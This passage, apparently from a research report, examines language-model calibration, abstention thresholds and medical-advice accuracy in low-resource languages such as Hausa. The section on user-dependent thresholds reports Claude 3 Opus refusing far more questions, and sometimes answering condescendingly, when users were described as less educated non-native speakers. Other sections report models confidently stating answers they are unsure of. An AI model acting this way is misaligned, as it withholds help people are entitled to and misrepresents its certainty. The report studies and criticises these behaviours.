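A classifier trained only on English was much worse. With a different kind of internal signal, its average AUROC on the capitals was about 56 in Bengali and 52 in Urdu, so in Urdu it was close to chance. Training on all five languages together made the classifier almost as good as one trained on the language being tested. Datta and colleagues' result is much like the one Du and colleagues got with thresholds, where a modest amount of labelled data in the user's language also achieved what English data could not.

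Zhou and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why some of a model's uncertainty is lost in languages other than English. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Developers normally read its confidence from the last layer, but the researchers also read it from earlier ones. In English, calibration was best at the last layer. In most other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3, and then got worse. The researchers suggest that the last layers adapt the model's output to English and make its confidence less reliable in other languages. Averaging the better-calibrated layers for each language reduced LLaMA3's calibration error from 22.4% to 6.0%. The method needs no retraining, but it needs labelled questions in each language and access to the model's internals.

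In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, Kang and Kim (2026) examined mathematics problems that models got wrong because they had misunderstood the question. The models often expressed uncertainty about the question's meaning in their reasoning, but then gave a confident final answer. Users may never see that reasoning, and someone who reads only Swahili, for example, often couldn't use it, because models often reason in English even when the question is in another language.

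Kang and Kim trained a model to call a translation program when its own understanding was unreliable. It learned to call the program mostly for low-resource languages, including Yoruba and Zulu, which were not in its training data for this task. Such a model acts on its own uncertainty, so users don't have to guess when it is unsure.

### How people read confident and hesitant wording

Users see phrases such as "it's definitely" or "I think" instead of a probability, and these phrases may not match the model's internal confidence or mean the same to every reader. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to read AI answers and estimate how likely the AI seemed to think each one was correct. Compared with English speakers, Hindi and Italian speakers gave higher estimates for the phrases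 meant to express the least confidence, and Japanese speakers gave lower estimates for the phrases meant to express the most.

The researchers then used these judgements to score the wording of open models. On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by their wording and then the percentages they stated when asked. On average, calibration was better in English than in the other languages. In open-ended answers, the calibration error of the models' wording was 49 points, so a reader would have learned little from the wording about whether an answer was correct.

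Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how often strong wording accompanies a wrong answer. They gave 7,494 exam questions to GPT-4o and two Llama models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted the models to include a phrase expressing a degree of certainty. Speakers of each language rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and the researchers trained a program on these ratings to label the Llama phrases.

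GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded answers in English, 18% in Mandarin, and 15 or 16% in the other three languages. Its overall error rates were 19% in English and 24% in Mandarin, so strong wording was some indication of accuracy. It was almost no indication for the smallest Llama model, which in Japanese was wrong in 70% of its strongly worded answers and 69% of all its answers.

How often a model uses strong wording also affects how many confident errors users see. GPT-4o used strong wording in about 42% of its English answers and 80% of its Mandarin answers. Per 1,000 questions in each language, roughly 47 English answers and 144 Mandarin answers would be both strongly worded and wrong. A Mandarin speaker would therefore see about three times as many confident errors, even though the error rate among strongly worded answers was less than twice as high in Mandarin.

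In Japanese, GPT-4o hedged more, with weak wording in 59% of its answers. That would protect users if they took the hedges seriously. To test whether they do, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German and Japanese. (They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it.) Participants saw a hard geography question, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

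The same Japanese speakers relied on the AI more often when the phrase was in Japanese than when it was in English, whether the wording was weak, moderate or strong. With strong wording, they relied on it 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English. Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by GPT-4o's error rates and estimated that, despite the extra hedging in Japanese, people would rely on a wrong answer in 11.7% of strongly worded cases in Japanese, compared with 7.5% in English.

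Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese speakers read strong phrases as less certain, while Rathi and colleagues found that Japanese speakers relied on such phrases more. These results seem inconsistent, but the studies differed in their participants, phrases and tasks. A person may think an AI sounds only fairly sure and still decide to act on its answer.

Unlike sole-source users, everyone in the experiment could choose to look up the answer. Someone who can't might ignore hedges even more because any answer seems better than none, or might become more cautious because a mistake would do serious harm. The experiment doesn't show which. The researchers also asked the models to use these phrases. Assistants usually answer plainly, and people rely on a plain answer even more than on one that begins "It's definitely".

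### Reliance where people have few other sources

The five languages in that study and the seven that Terranova and colleagues used all have plenty of text available. Both teams chose languages whose speakers were easy to recruit online, and both warn that the risks may differ in low-resource languages. No comparable experiments with speakers of Hausa, Yoruba or Swahili appear to have been published.

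The closest evidence comes from *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025), a study with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. The workers, known as ASHAs, are mostly women with a high-school education who advise families on pregnancy and newborn care, often with little training and slow access to experts. They compared four versions of a WhatsApp-style chatbot that gave the same health advice, framed in different ways. One was neutral, one described what other ASHAs usually do, one told stories about individual ASHAs, and one used formal language on behalf of the health department.

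The workers liked the story version best, but they often trusted it even when its advice was wrong. They liked the official voice least, and it made them more likely to pause, check the advice elsewhere and reject what seemed inconsistent. Both effects were stronger when the official guidance clashed with actual conditions.

The study varied who seemed to be speaking but not how sure the chatbot sounded, so it doesn't show how ASHAs interpret hedges. It does show that people's reliance on an answer can change while its facts stay the same. If a company tunes an assistant to sound warm and familiar in a local language, users could catch a smaller share of its errors even if it makes no more of them. The official voice may help a parent less than it helped the ASHAs, who have training and supervisors. A parent who becomes suspicious but has nobody to ask can only ignore the advice or follow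 it anyway.

### What a calibration test should measure for these users

For a person with no other evidence, the wording of an answer is often the only warning that it may be wrong. A calibration test for such users therefore has to follow an error all the way to the person who acts on it. For each kind of wording $w$ (plain, hedged, strongly worded and so on), let $s_w$ be the share of questions that get it, $e_w$ the share of those answers that are wrong, and $r_w$ the share of people who would act on them. The share of questions that end with someone acting on a wrong answer is then

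$$\sum_w s_w \, e_w \, r_w$$

Suppose an assistant is asked 100 questions in each of two languages. In both, it answers 50 plainly and gets 10% of those wrong, hedges on 30 and gets 40% of those wrong, and abstains on the other 20. Users act on 90% of the plain answers in both languages, but they act on 30% of the hedged answers in the first language and 60% in the second. They therefore act on about 8 wrong answers in the first language and 12 in the second. Testing only the model would not reveal this difference, because it is equally accurate and hedges equally often in both languages.

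Replacing $e_w$ with $1 - e_w$ gives the share of questions on which people act on a right answer, which is 46% in the first language and 51% in the second. A test should measure this share as well as the share on which people act on a wrong answer, because an assistant could bring the wrong-answer share close to zero by hedging on everything until nobody acted on its answers.

The test should use the wording and threshold that users get in their own language, since a threshold or detector that works in English may fail in Tamil or Urdu. It should also report AUROC or a similar measure, so that a model that is unsure of everything, like LLaMA3 in Yoruba, isn't judged well calibrated. The test should use questions that these users ask, because a threshold set on translated exam questions may be far too low for questions about a remedy sold in one market.

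The value of $r_w$ has to come from people who cannot look up the answer, at least during the experiment. They should also read the whole reply, not just its first few words, because tone and detail can affect trust too.

None of this requires a very large study. Terranova and colleagues recruited ten people per language to judge 80 phrases, and Du and colleagues got most of the benefit of a new threshold from 200 labelled questions. For Hausa, finding the right participants would be harder. Online recruitment sites mostly reach people who have a good connection and often read English, and the parent in northern Nigeria has neither advantage. Researchers would probably have to work through clinics, schools or radio stations. Wadhwa and colleagues took a similar approach in Rajasthan, working with a local organization that had spent a decade training health workers.

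## When an assistant should say that it does not know

Even a model with well-calibrated confidence needs a rule for when to abstain. *Why language models hallucinate*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proposes a scoring rule that provides one. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence level that the test maker chooses and states in the question.

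### How a penalty sets the threshold

If a model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying this by $1-t$ leaves $p-t$, so answering beats abstaining only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A wrong answer loses 1 point at $t=0.5$ and 9 points at $t=0.9$. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for $t=0.75$, but its formula gives 3.) Setting $t=0$ removes the penalty and gives ordinary accuracy scoring, under which any guess is worth making.

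The researchers looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades responses from 1 to 10, and they suspected it would still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Global MMLU also rewards guessing. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer on its four-option questions would make a blind guess worth nothing on average.

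Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Several Indian entrance exams have used them, and the American SAT once did. The researchers add that the test should state the threshold to the model. If the penalty is hidden, a model that rarely abstains scores best when the penalty is small, and one that often abstains scores best when it is large, so the ranking depends on a penalty the models could not take into account. If the threshold $t$ is stated, a single model can do best at every level by abstaining more as $t$ rises.

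A tester can check whether a model adjusts in this way. Suppose a tester asks a model the same 1,000 Hausa questions twice. When told to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, the model answers 800 and gets 720 right. When told to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, it answers 600 and gets 576 right, or 96%, which is above the threshold. But of the 200 answers it dropped in the second run, only 144 were right, or 72%. If the model judged its confidence correctly, between 75% and 90% of those would have been right, so it is a little overconfident in that range. The check works for any model because it doesn't require access to internal probabilities.

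### Results on tests that penalize errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%.

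Models have improved quickly on this test. When it appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the top model scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy.

Fable 5.2, the model with the highest score, gets 79% of the questions right. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right. Fable 5.2's rate is 57%, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it abstains.

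The lowest hallucination rate, 4%, belongs to two versions of Google's Gemini 4. With a rate that low, a model can't give more than 4 or 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, however little it knows. Neither version is among the top three on the main score, which implies that each got at most about two-thirds of the questions right. Suppose one of them got 60% right and 1.6% wrong. It would lose to Fable 5.2 by 58 to 67 with a penalty of 1 point. If a wrong answer cost 4 points, it would win by 54 to 31. (Fable 5.2 might abstain more if it knew about the larger penalty.)

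However, a low hallucination rate doesn't by itself make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate, 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions.

Anthropic ran an earlier version of the test on Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. It scored 57, slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. The newer model abstained less and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, so each extra right answer came with roughly one extra wrong answer. People who catch most errors might prefer the newer model, but someone who catches none and could lose a crop or a month's income to a wrong answer would do better with the older one.

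More computing effort can have the same effect. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it found that letting the model think before answering improved its net score, but that an even higher effort setting added both right and wrong answers and lowered the score. Global MMLU has no penalty for wrong answers, so only the extra right answers would have counted there.

None of these results is broken down by human language. Artificial Analysis gives scores by subject and by programming language, and Anthropic's hallucination results for Mythos 5.1 are totals for one set of questions. The nearest thing to a multilingual result comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic used all of ECLeKTic, the 12-language test of facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, and counted abstentions separately from errors. (For Opus 4.6, it had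 asked each question only in the language of the article, which is easier.)

Anthropic published the results as a chart. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the document, the model was wrong on 12.1% of the questions and unsure on 55.2%, which leaves about 33% right. Abstaining on more than half of a set of very obscure questions seems sensible, but when the model answered, it was wrong 27% of the time. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, those answers would have scored slightly below zero, and a model that abstained on every question would have scored higher. The 12 languages include Hindi and Indonesian but no African language.

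People also ask about things that do not exist, especially when they half-remember a name. Anthropic tested this by inventing concepts and asking the model both whether each one exists and how people typically apply it. It counted the model as dishonest if it rejected the concept when asked directly but answered the other question as if the concept were real. According to the same outside summary, Mythos Preview's honesty rate on this test was 80%, the highest of the Claude models compared. A farmer who misremembers a pesticide's name and asks how much to mix with water is asking the second kind of question, and the assistant may well give a dose for a product that does not exist.

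A threshold also fails if the model doesn't apply it to what it writes. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

### A threshold for a particular user

With a penalty of 1 point, a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer earns. The OpenAI paper says that an ideal penalty might reflect the likely real-world harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A formula can still show what a developer would need to know about those users. The one that follows is an illustration, not an established standard, and its values are invented.

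Let $B$ be the value of a right answer to the user and $L$ the loss from a wrong answer that the user acts on. As before, $F$ is the value of the user's fallback and $c$ is the chance of catching an error. If the assistant abstains, the user gets $F$. If it answers, there are three possible outcomes. With probability $p$ the answer is right and the user gets $B$. With probability $(1-p)c$ it is wrong but the user notices and goes back to the fallback, worth $F$. With probability $(1-p)(1-c)$ the user acts on the error and loses $L$. Answering is therefore better than abstaining when

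$$pB+(1-p)\big[cF-(1-c)L\big] > F$$

Moving the terms in $F$ to one side turns this into

$$p\,(B-F) > (1-p)(1-c)(F+L)$$

The left side is what the user gains over the fallback when the answer is right, and the right side is what the user loses, compared with the fallback, when an error gets through. Solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{(1-c)(F+L)}{(B-F)+(1-c)(F+L)}$$

This is the same scoring rule with a penalty of $(1-c)(F+L)/(B-F)$ points. A penalty of 1 is right only for users for whom the numerator and denominator are equal.

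Suppose three farmers ask an assistant which unfamiliar maize seed in the market will grow on their land. A right answer leads to a better harvest, valued at 1, and a wrong one leads to a failed crop and a debt, valued at −4. Amina can show the answer to an agricultural officer who spots four in five errors. If the assistant can't help, she can plant her usual seed, which is valued at 0.6. Bala also has his usual seed, but he has nobody to check the answer. Hadiza has nobody to check the answer and no seed left, so without an answer she will leave her field empty.

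| | $c$ | $F$ | Threshold if $L=4$ | Threshold if $L=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Bala | 0 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Hadiza | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The assistant should answer Bala only if it is at least 92% sure, because he can't catch an error and has something decent to lose by trusting one. Hadiza can't catch an error either, but her threshold is lower because she is left with nothing if the assistant abstains. The penalty for a wrong answer should be 2.3 points for Amina, 4 for Hadiza and 11.5 for Bala.

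The last column shows the thresholds for a question with lower stakes, such as which market is paying more for maize this week, where a wrong answer might do half as much harm as a right answer does good. Hadiza's threshold is then slightly below Amina's. The two are equal when $L$ is 0.6. A person with no check and no fallback should get more answers than a person with both if $L$ is below 0.6, and fewer if it is above. So an assistant should not be more cautious with everyone who can't check its answers, because when the stakes are low enough, the lack of a fallback is a stronger reason to answer than the lack of a check is to hold back.

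$F$ is the value of what the person will do after hearing "I don't know", and few people do nothing. If Hadiza would pick a seed at random, with a fair chance of losing money on it, $F$ might be −1, which would lower her threshold at high stakes from 0.80 to 0.60. The threshold would be lower still if she would ask a trader who profits from selling her the wrong seed. An assistant that abstains to protect users may therefore send them to a worse source.

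A developer often has to choose one threshold for everybody, so it is useful to know how much value each person loses under the wrong threshold. Suppose the assistant gets 100 high-stakes questions of this kind. It is 95% sure of 60 answers, 85% sure of 20 and 75% sure of the other 20, and its confidence is accurate. The table gives the total value to each farmer under three thresholds.

| | 0.70 (100 answers, 11 wrong) | 0.80 (80 answers, 6 wrong) | 0.92 (60 answers, 3 wrong) |
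|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 85 | 84 | 80 |
| Bala | 45 | 62 | 69 |
| Hadiza | 45 | 50 | 45 |

The choice of threshold makes little difference to Amina, because she catches most of the errors and has her own seed when the assistant gives no answer. Bala loses more than a third of the value if the developer picks the threshold that suits Amina. A threshold of 0.80 is the best one for Hadiza, and it gives Amina 1 point less and Bala 7 points less than their own best thresholds would.

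The formula is too simple in three ways. It assumes that users never reject a right answer, but suspicious users do, which lowers the benefit of answering and raises the threshold. It also treats a caught error as harmless, though checking may take Amina a day's walk. Finally, $c$ varies between errors, because an answer that recommends planting in the wrong season is easier to catch than one that confuses two similar seeds.

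An assistant can also usually answer part of a question. It may be 97% sure that a variety needs well-drained soil and only 60% sure that it resists a particular insect. It can then state the first point, say that it does not know the second, and suggest what to ask the seller. The OpenAI researchers accept that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out partial answers, hedges and the size of a mistake. Applying a threshold to each claim separately would help all three farmers, provided that each claim is useful on its own. Knowing which drug to give, for example, is of little use without knowing the dose.

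### Abstention in low-resource languages

A model can apply any of these thresholds in Hausa only if it can identify which of its Hausa answers are doubtful, but models tend to be overconfident outside English.

Partial knowledge of a language can make it harder for an assistant to tell when to say that it does not know. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply answer a Māori question with "I don't know", while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Today's large models have the same problem in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, in which they answer most, but far from all, exam questions correctly.

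Local facts are especially difficult because few people have written them down. The OpenAI paper includes a mathematical result about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The opening day of a rural clinic is the same kind of fact, because a model can't work it out from anything else about the clinic. In a language with little text, more such facts will appear once or not at all. Later training can teach the model to say that it does not know them, so users need not see this many errors.

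In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) took existing abstention methods, most of them developed on English questions, and tested them in other languages. The gap in performance between high- and low-resource languages was as large as 20.5%.

The team then tried a different method, in which the model proposes an answer, writes several comments on it in languages related to the user's, and uses the comments to decide whether to answer or abstain. This improved the decisions by up to 9.2% in low-resource languages. The models tested are now several generations old, so the measured size of the gap is out of date, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model.

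Like the opinions of the guru's followers in Goldman's example, the comments are useful only if they agree with right answers more often than with wrong ones. That is plausible when the model has learned a fact but fails to recall it in the user's language, because a comment in a neighbouring language may include the fact. It is much less plausible when the training text contains the error in every language.

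Resetting the threshold for each language, as Du and colleagues did more recently for Tamil, takes less computation than generating several comments for every reply. The two approaches could also be combined, with comments helping to separate right answers from wrong ones and a threshold then setting how many answers to show.

Neither approach can give speakers of a low-resource language as many reliable answers as English speakers get. Hausa speakers will see either more abstentions or more false answers, depending on the threshold. For Bala, the extra abstentions are clearly the lesser harm. For Hadiza, they may not be. A developer who reports only the accuracy of displayed answers would miss the answers withheld from her.

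### Whether the threshold should depend on who is asking

If Amina and Bala should get different thresholds, perhaps the assistant should work out which of them it is talking to, but there is some evidence that this can go badly.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of invented users before test questions. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and SciQ, a set of school science questions. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Some of its replies to the less educated users were also condescending.

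When a model withholds information it has from people who are less able to catch errors, it can look like it is applying a higher confidence threshold for them, but the two differ in which answers the model drops. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.92 removes only the answers with confidence in that range, and everyone still gets the answers above it. A model that withholds information also drops answers that it would give to someone else with near certainty.

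Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions and the model refuses 36 when it has no biography and 110 when it has one, and that the 110 include all of the 36. The tester can look up how the model answered the other 74 when it had no biography. If 70 of those answers were right, the refusals prevented 4 errors but also withheld 70 right answers. The withheld answers were about 95% accurate, which is above even Bala's threshold, so concern for his safety could not justify withholding them. If only 55 of the 74 were right, the withheld answers were 74% accurate, and Bala and Hadiza would be better off without them, but Amina, whose threshold is 0.70, would still be worse off.

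Claude 3 Opus could probably have correctly answered many of the questions it declined, since they were about elementary science. The stakes were also low, which calls for a lower confidence threshold for answering. Condescension is unjustified at any threshold because it doesn't help users judge whether an answer is right.

The study has limits. The users were invented, and few real people introduce themselves with a paragraph about their schooling. All the questions were in English, so the results don't show what happens to someone who writes in Hausa and gives no other sign of who they are. Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024. Anthropic reports that the newer Mythos 5.1 rarely refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics, which is encouraging, but an overall rate can't show whether the remaining refusals fall mostly on certain users. Repeating the experiment would take little work, because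 it needs only existing questions and a few paragraphs of biography. A useful version would include Hausa and Yoruba and vary the users' education, what they can check, and what they will do without an answer.

Education and fluency are poor evidence of either $c$ or $F$. A woman with little schooling may live next door to a midwife she can ask, while a lawyer in Ohio knows no more about seed than Hadiza does and may be less inclined to doubt a fluent answer. Estimates based on education and fluency will often be wrong about the individual, and wrong in the same direction for everyone who writes like a non-native speaker.

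The question is usually a better guide than the user to where the threshold should be. "How many tablets can I give a two-year-old?" has high stakes whoever asks it, and "What is the capital of Kiribati?" seldom does. In the example of the three farmers, lowering the stakes moved Hadiza's threshold from 0.80 to 0.33, which is more than any two farmers' thresholds differed on the same high-stakes question. An assistant that set its threshold by the stakes alone would therefore get much of the benefit without knowing anything about the user. In the example with 100 questions, a common threshold of 0.80 gave the three farmers 196 points altogether, compared with about 204 if each had the best threshold. The loss could be larger with other invented values, particularly if most users were like Bala.

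An assistant can ask for more detail when it would change the answer. The answer to a one-line question such as "Is there a nurse or a pharmacist you can speak to today?" gives the assistant better information about the user's options than any guess based on the user's spelling, and helps it say something more useful than "I don't know". In an emergency even a short delay can do harm, so the assistant should first give whatever it is sure of.

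The organisation that offers the assistant may know its users better than the model can. A charity that serves farmers without access to an agricultural officer could set a threshold of 90% in the instructions that the model reads before every conversation, and a hospital whose nurses have the guidelines to hand could set a lower one. The OpenAI proposal lets the test maker put the threshold in those instructions or in the question, but it doesn't assume that existing models would follow the number correctly. Before relying on it, the charity would need to run the same questions in Hausa at two or more thresholds and check how often the answers dropped at a higher threshold were right.

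## Wrong answers about health and voting

In the example of the three farmers, the loss from a wrong answer was an invented number, and anyone who missed an error acted on it. Real errors vary more, and recent studies of medical and voting advice contain enough examples to suggest which errors are likely to hurt people, although none of the researchers tracked what happened to users.

### Noticing, acting and harm

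A wrong answer does damage if the user fails to notice the error, acts on it, and loses something as a result. As before, $c$ is the chance that the user notices and $L$ is the loss. If $a$ is the chance that a user who misses the error acts on it, the expected loss from one wrong answer is

$$(1-c)\times a\times L$$

Here are three wrong answers with invented values:

| Wrong answer | $c$ | $a$ | $L$ | Expected loss |
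|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tuberculosis patient who feels well can stop treatment after two months | 0.1 | 0.7 | 100 | 63 |
| Election Day is one day later than it really is | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20 | 3.6 |
| Unreadable text in reply to a question about a child's fever | 1 | – | – | 0 |

These three errors count equally in an accuracy score. Patients are unlikely to notice that the advice to stop tuberculosis treatment early is wrong, because it fits how they feel, and they can follow it easily because it means doing less. The advice is also very harmful. Stopping early is a major cause of resistance to rifampicin, one of the main drugs, and the patient can pass a resistant infection to people who never used the assistant. A voter given the wrong date, by contrast, will probably see the right one on a poster.

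The zero in the last row covers only the harm from acting on the text. The child still needs help, and raters in a study of medical answers in Hausa disagreed about how to count that unmet need.

### Clinical answers in English and Hausa

Gabriel and colleagues wrote 12 questions in English about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and a fluent speaker wrote matching versions in Hausa. For each disease, one question asked about treatment and one described an emergency, such as a child too ill to drink. A third invited a dangerous answer, such as agreeing that a tuberculosis patient could stop treatment early, and the fourth asked whether a traditional remedy would be enough.

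The researchers put the questions to five models that can run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection, two of them trained further on medical text. They also tested one frontier model, one of the most capable systems available, through Google's Gemini service. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the 128 responses against Nigerian treatment guidelines without seeing each other's scores. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partial or vague answer, 0 for a wrong, missing or unintelligible answer, and −1 for an actively harmful answer.

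| Average score | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five local models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| One frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

Across all six models, answers about sickle cell disease had the best average score in English (1.85) and the worst in Hausa (−0.30). One of the four Hausa questions about the disease used a Yoruba word for the remedy, which seems to have confused the models.

The local models failed in different ways. MedGemma 4B, one of the medical models, timed out on most of the Hausa questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili, an unrelated language. Gemma 2 9B scored highest, at 0.67, but often refused to answer. Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell the most, from 1.83 to −0.33, and it was one of the two models most prone to giving harmful answers. A parent will notice a blank screen or a reply in Swahili, but may not notice a wrong treatment described in readable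 Hausa.

The average score doesn't distinguish harmful answers from blank ones. A model that gives one correct answer and two harmful ones averages 0, as does a model that gives three blank replies. The score of −0.03 therefore doesn't mean that the typical answer was slightly harmful.

Gabriel and colleagues define a Dangerous Confidence Rate, the share of all responses that are wrong, confident and unhedged, to pick out the errors that people are likely to act on. If a model gets 30 of 100 answers wrong, hedges on 12 of those and states the other 18 with confidence, its rate is 18%. This is a better guide to risk than the error rate, but the paper gives no values for any of the six models. The measure also ignores severity, so a wrong vitamin dose would count the same as advice to abandon tuberculosis treatment.

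The study is small, and the frontier result is its weakest part. The researchers say they lost some of the frontier model's answers to service errors, and the number lost can be worked out from the published averages. The Hausa average for malaria, 0.15, equals 3 points over 20 responses, or five models answering four questions each, so the sixth model is missing. The sickle cell averages also fit 20 responses, and only the tuberculosis averages fit 24. The frontier model's scores are therefore based on four answers in each language, all about tuberculosis. A model that gave harmful Hausa answers a third of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of giving no harmful answers to four questions.

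The fall in the local models' scores is much better supported, because it is based on 60 responses in each language. The second rater gave those models a Hausa average of 0.18 instead of −0.03, which is still very low. However, neither rater had clinical training, and the paper's reference list still contains notes to check the edition and year of the guidelines.

### Whether an unintelligible reply counts as harm

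The raters agreed fairly well on correctness but not on which responses were harmful. They gave the same harm label to 82.8% of the responses, which sounds high, but both considered most responses harmless, so they would have agreed on about 78% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far raters get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.828-0.78}{1-0.78}\approx 0.22$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Nearly all of the 22 disputed responses were unintelligible or evasive Hausa replies to emergency questions. One rater called them harmful because a family in danger did not get the advice it needed, while the other looked for harmful content and found none.

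Gabriel and colleagues settled the dispute with a rule that a reply counted as harmful if it failed to give the urgent advice in an emergency, even if it was gibberish. Gibberish in answer to an ordinary question did not count. Under the original labels, 38% of the local models' Hausa responses were harmful, compared with 5% in English. The rule lowered the number of harmful Hausa responses from 23 to 15, or 25%. The researchers wrote the rule after seeing the disagreement, so they report both figures and don't treat the second as a new measurement of agreement.

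Both raters had a point, because the harm from an unintelligible reply depends on what the user does next. A parent who gives up on the assistant and leaves for the clinic loses a few minutes, but one who keeps rephrasing the question, or takes a vague reply as reassurance, may delay care overnight. A test could record dangerous instructions and missing urgent instructions separately, and they need different solutions. For missing urgent instructions, a developer could have a Hausa-speaking nurse write a fixed message that appears whenever a question mentions a danger sign, although the software would first have to recognise the sign in Hausa.

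### The model that people can run

A clinic with a weak internet connection may choose a local model because a frontier model from the same company did well in a published test. Gabriel and colleagues argue that such results don't carry over to smaller models or to other languages. They have little evidence on frontier models, but *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same pattern. It tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, and two medical experts checked every translation.

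The five proprietary models averaged between 79% and 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, only 1.9 to 5.5 points below their averages in the six better-resourced languages. None of the other nine models, which anyone can download, got above 60% in those three languages. Training on medical text didn't solve the problem, since the three medical models lost between 14 and 21 points.

The choice of local model still makes a large difference. Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B had almost the same overall accuracy, about 65%, but Qwen2.5 lost 26.8 points in the lower-resource languages and Gemma 3 lost 9.7.

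Ten of the models also wrote free answers, which a language model scored from 1 to 5. The share scoring below 3 was 10% in English, 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. Wrong terminology and poor fluency were more common than low safety scores, so users might notice many of the faults. These figures are rough because Chen and colleagues compared the automatic scores with doctors' scores only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and in Japanese the two hardly agreed.

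Models can also stop abstaining when the language changes. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) is a medical benchmark of 28,800 samples in 15 languages, built from US government health pages and their professional translations. It covers truthfulness, fairness, privacy and resistance to misuse. In one task, the researchers told 13 models not to answer if they were unsure, then measured how often each abstained instead of giving a wrong answer. They call this honesty, though it measures abstention.

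| Abstention score | Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali | Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.7% | 84.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 90.7% | 24.5% |

A developer who tested only the first group would have thought the two models equally cautious. Phi-4-mini, the one small enough for modest hardware, nearly stopped abstaining in the languages where its users would most need it to abstain.

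Ghosh and colleagues also asked about drugs approved in 2025, too recently for any of the models to have learned about them. In the best-resourced languages, the proprietary models declined to answer at least about 90% of the time, while the three medical models declined only 29% to 39% of the time. *CLINIC* has weaknesses of its own. Language models wrote the questions and did much of the grading, the abstention score doesn't show how many right answers a model withheld, and all the models tested now have successors.

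Newer small models may do much better in Hausa than the five that Gabriel and colleagues tested. To find out, evaluators should test the exact system that a clinic will use, with the same compressed version of the model, instructions and time limit for a reply. The questions should come from the system's users. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and compared the answers of five models with those of local clinicians.

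### Health advice in real conversations

Test questions can't show how often people get dangerous advice in ordinary use. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) came closer to measuring this by paying 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. The histories contained 202,590 conversations, 15,555 of them about health.

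The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each reply from 1 to 7 on how likely it was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be and how adequate the warnings were, then gave an overall safety score. Each conversation got the score of its worst reply, and the researchers counted 3 or below as high-risk. For the 5,657 conversations by people who had already revealed something about their health, the model scored the replies again using a summary of that history.

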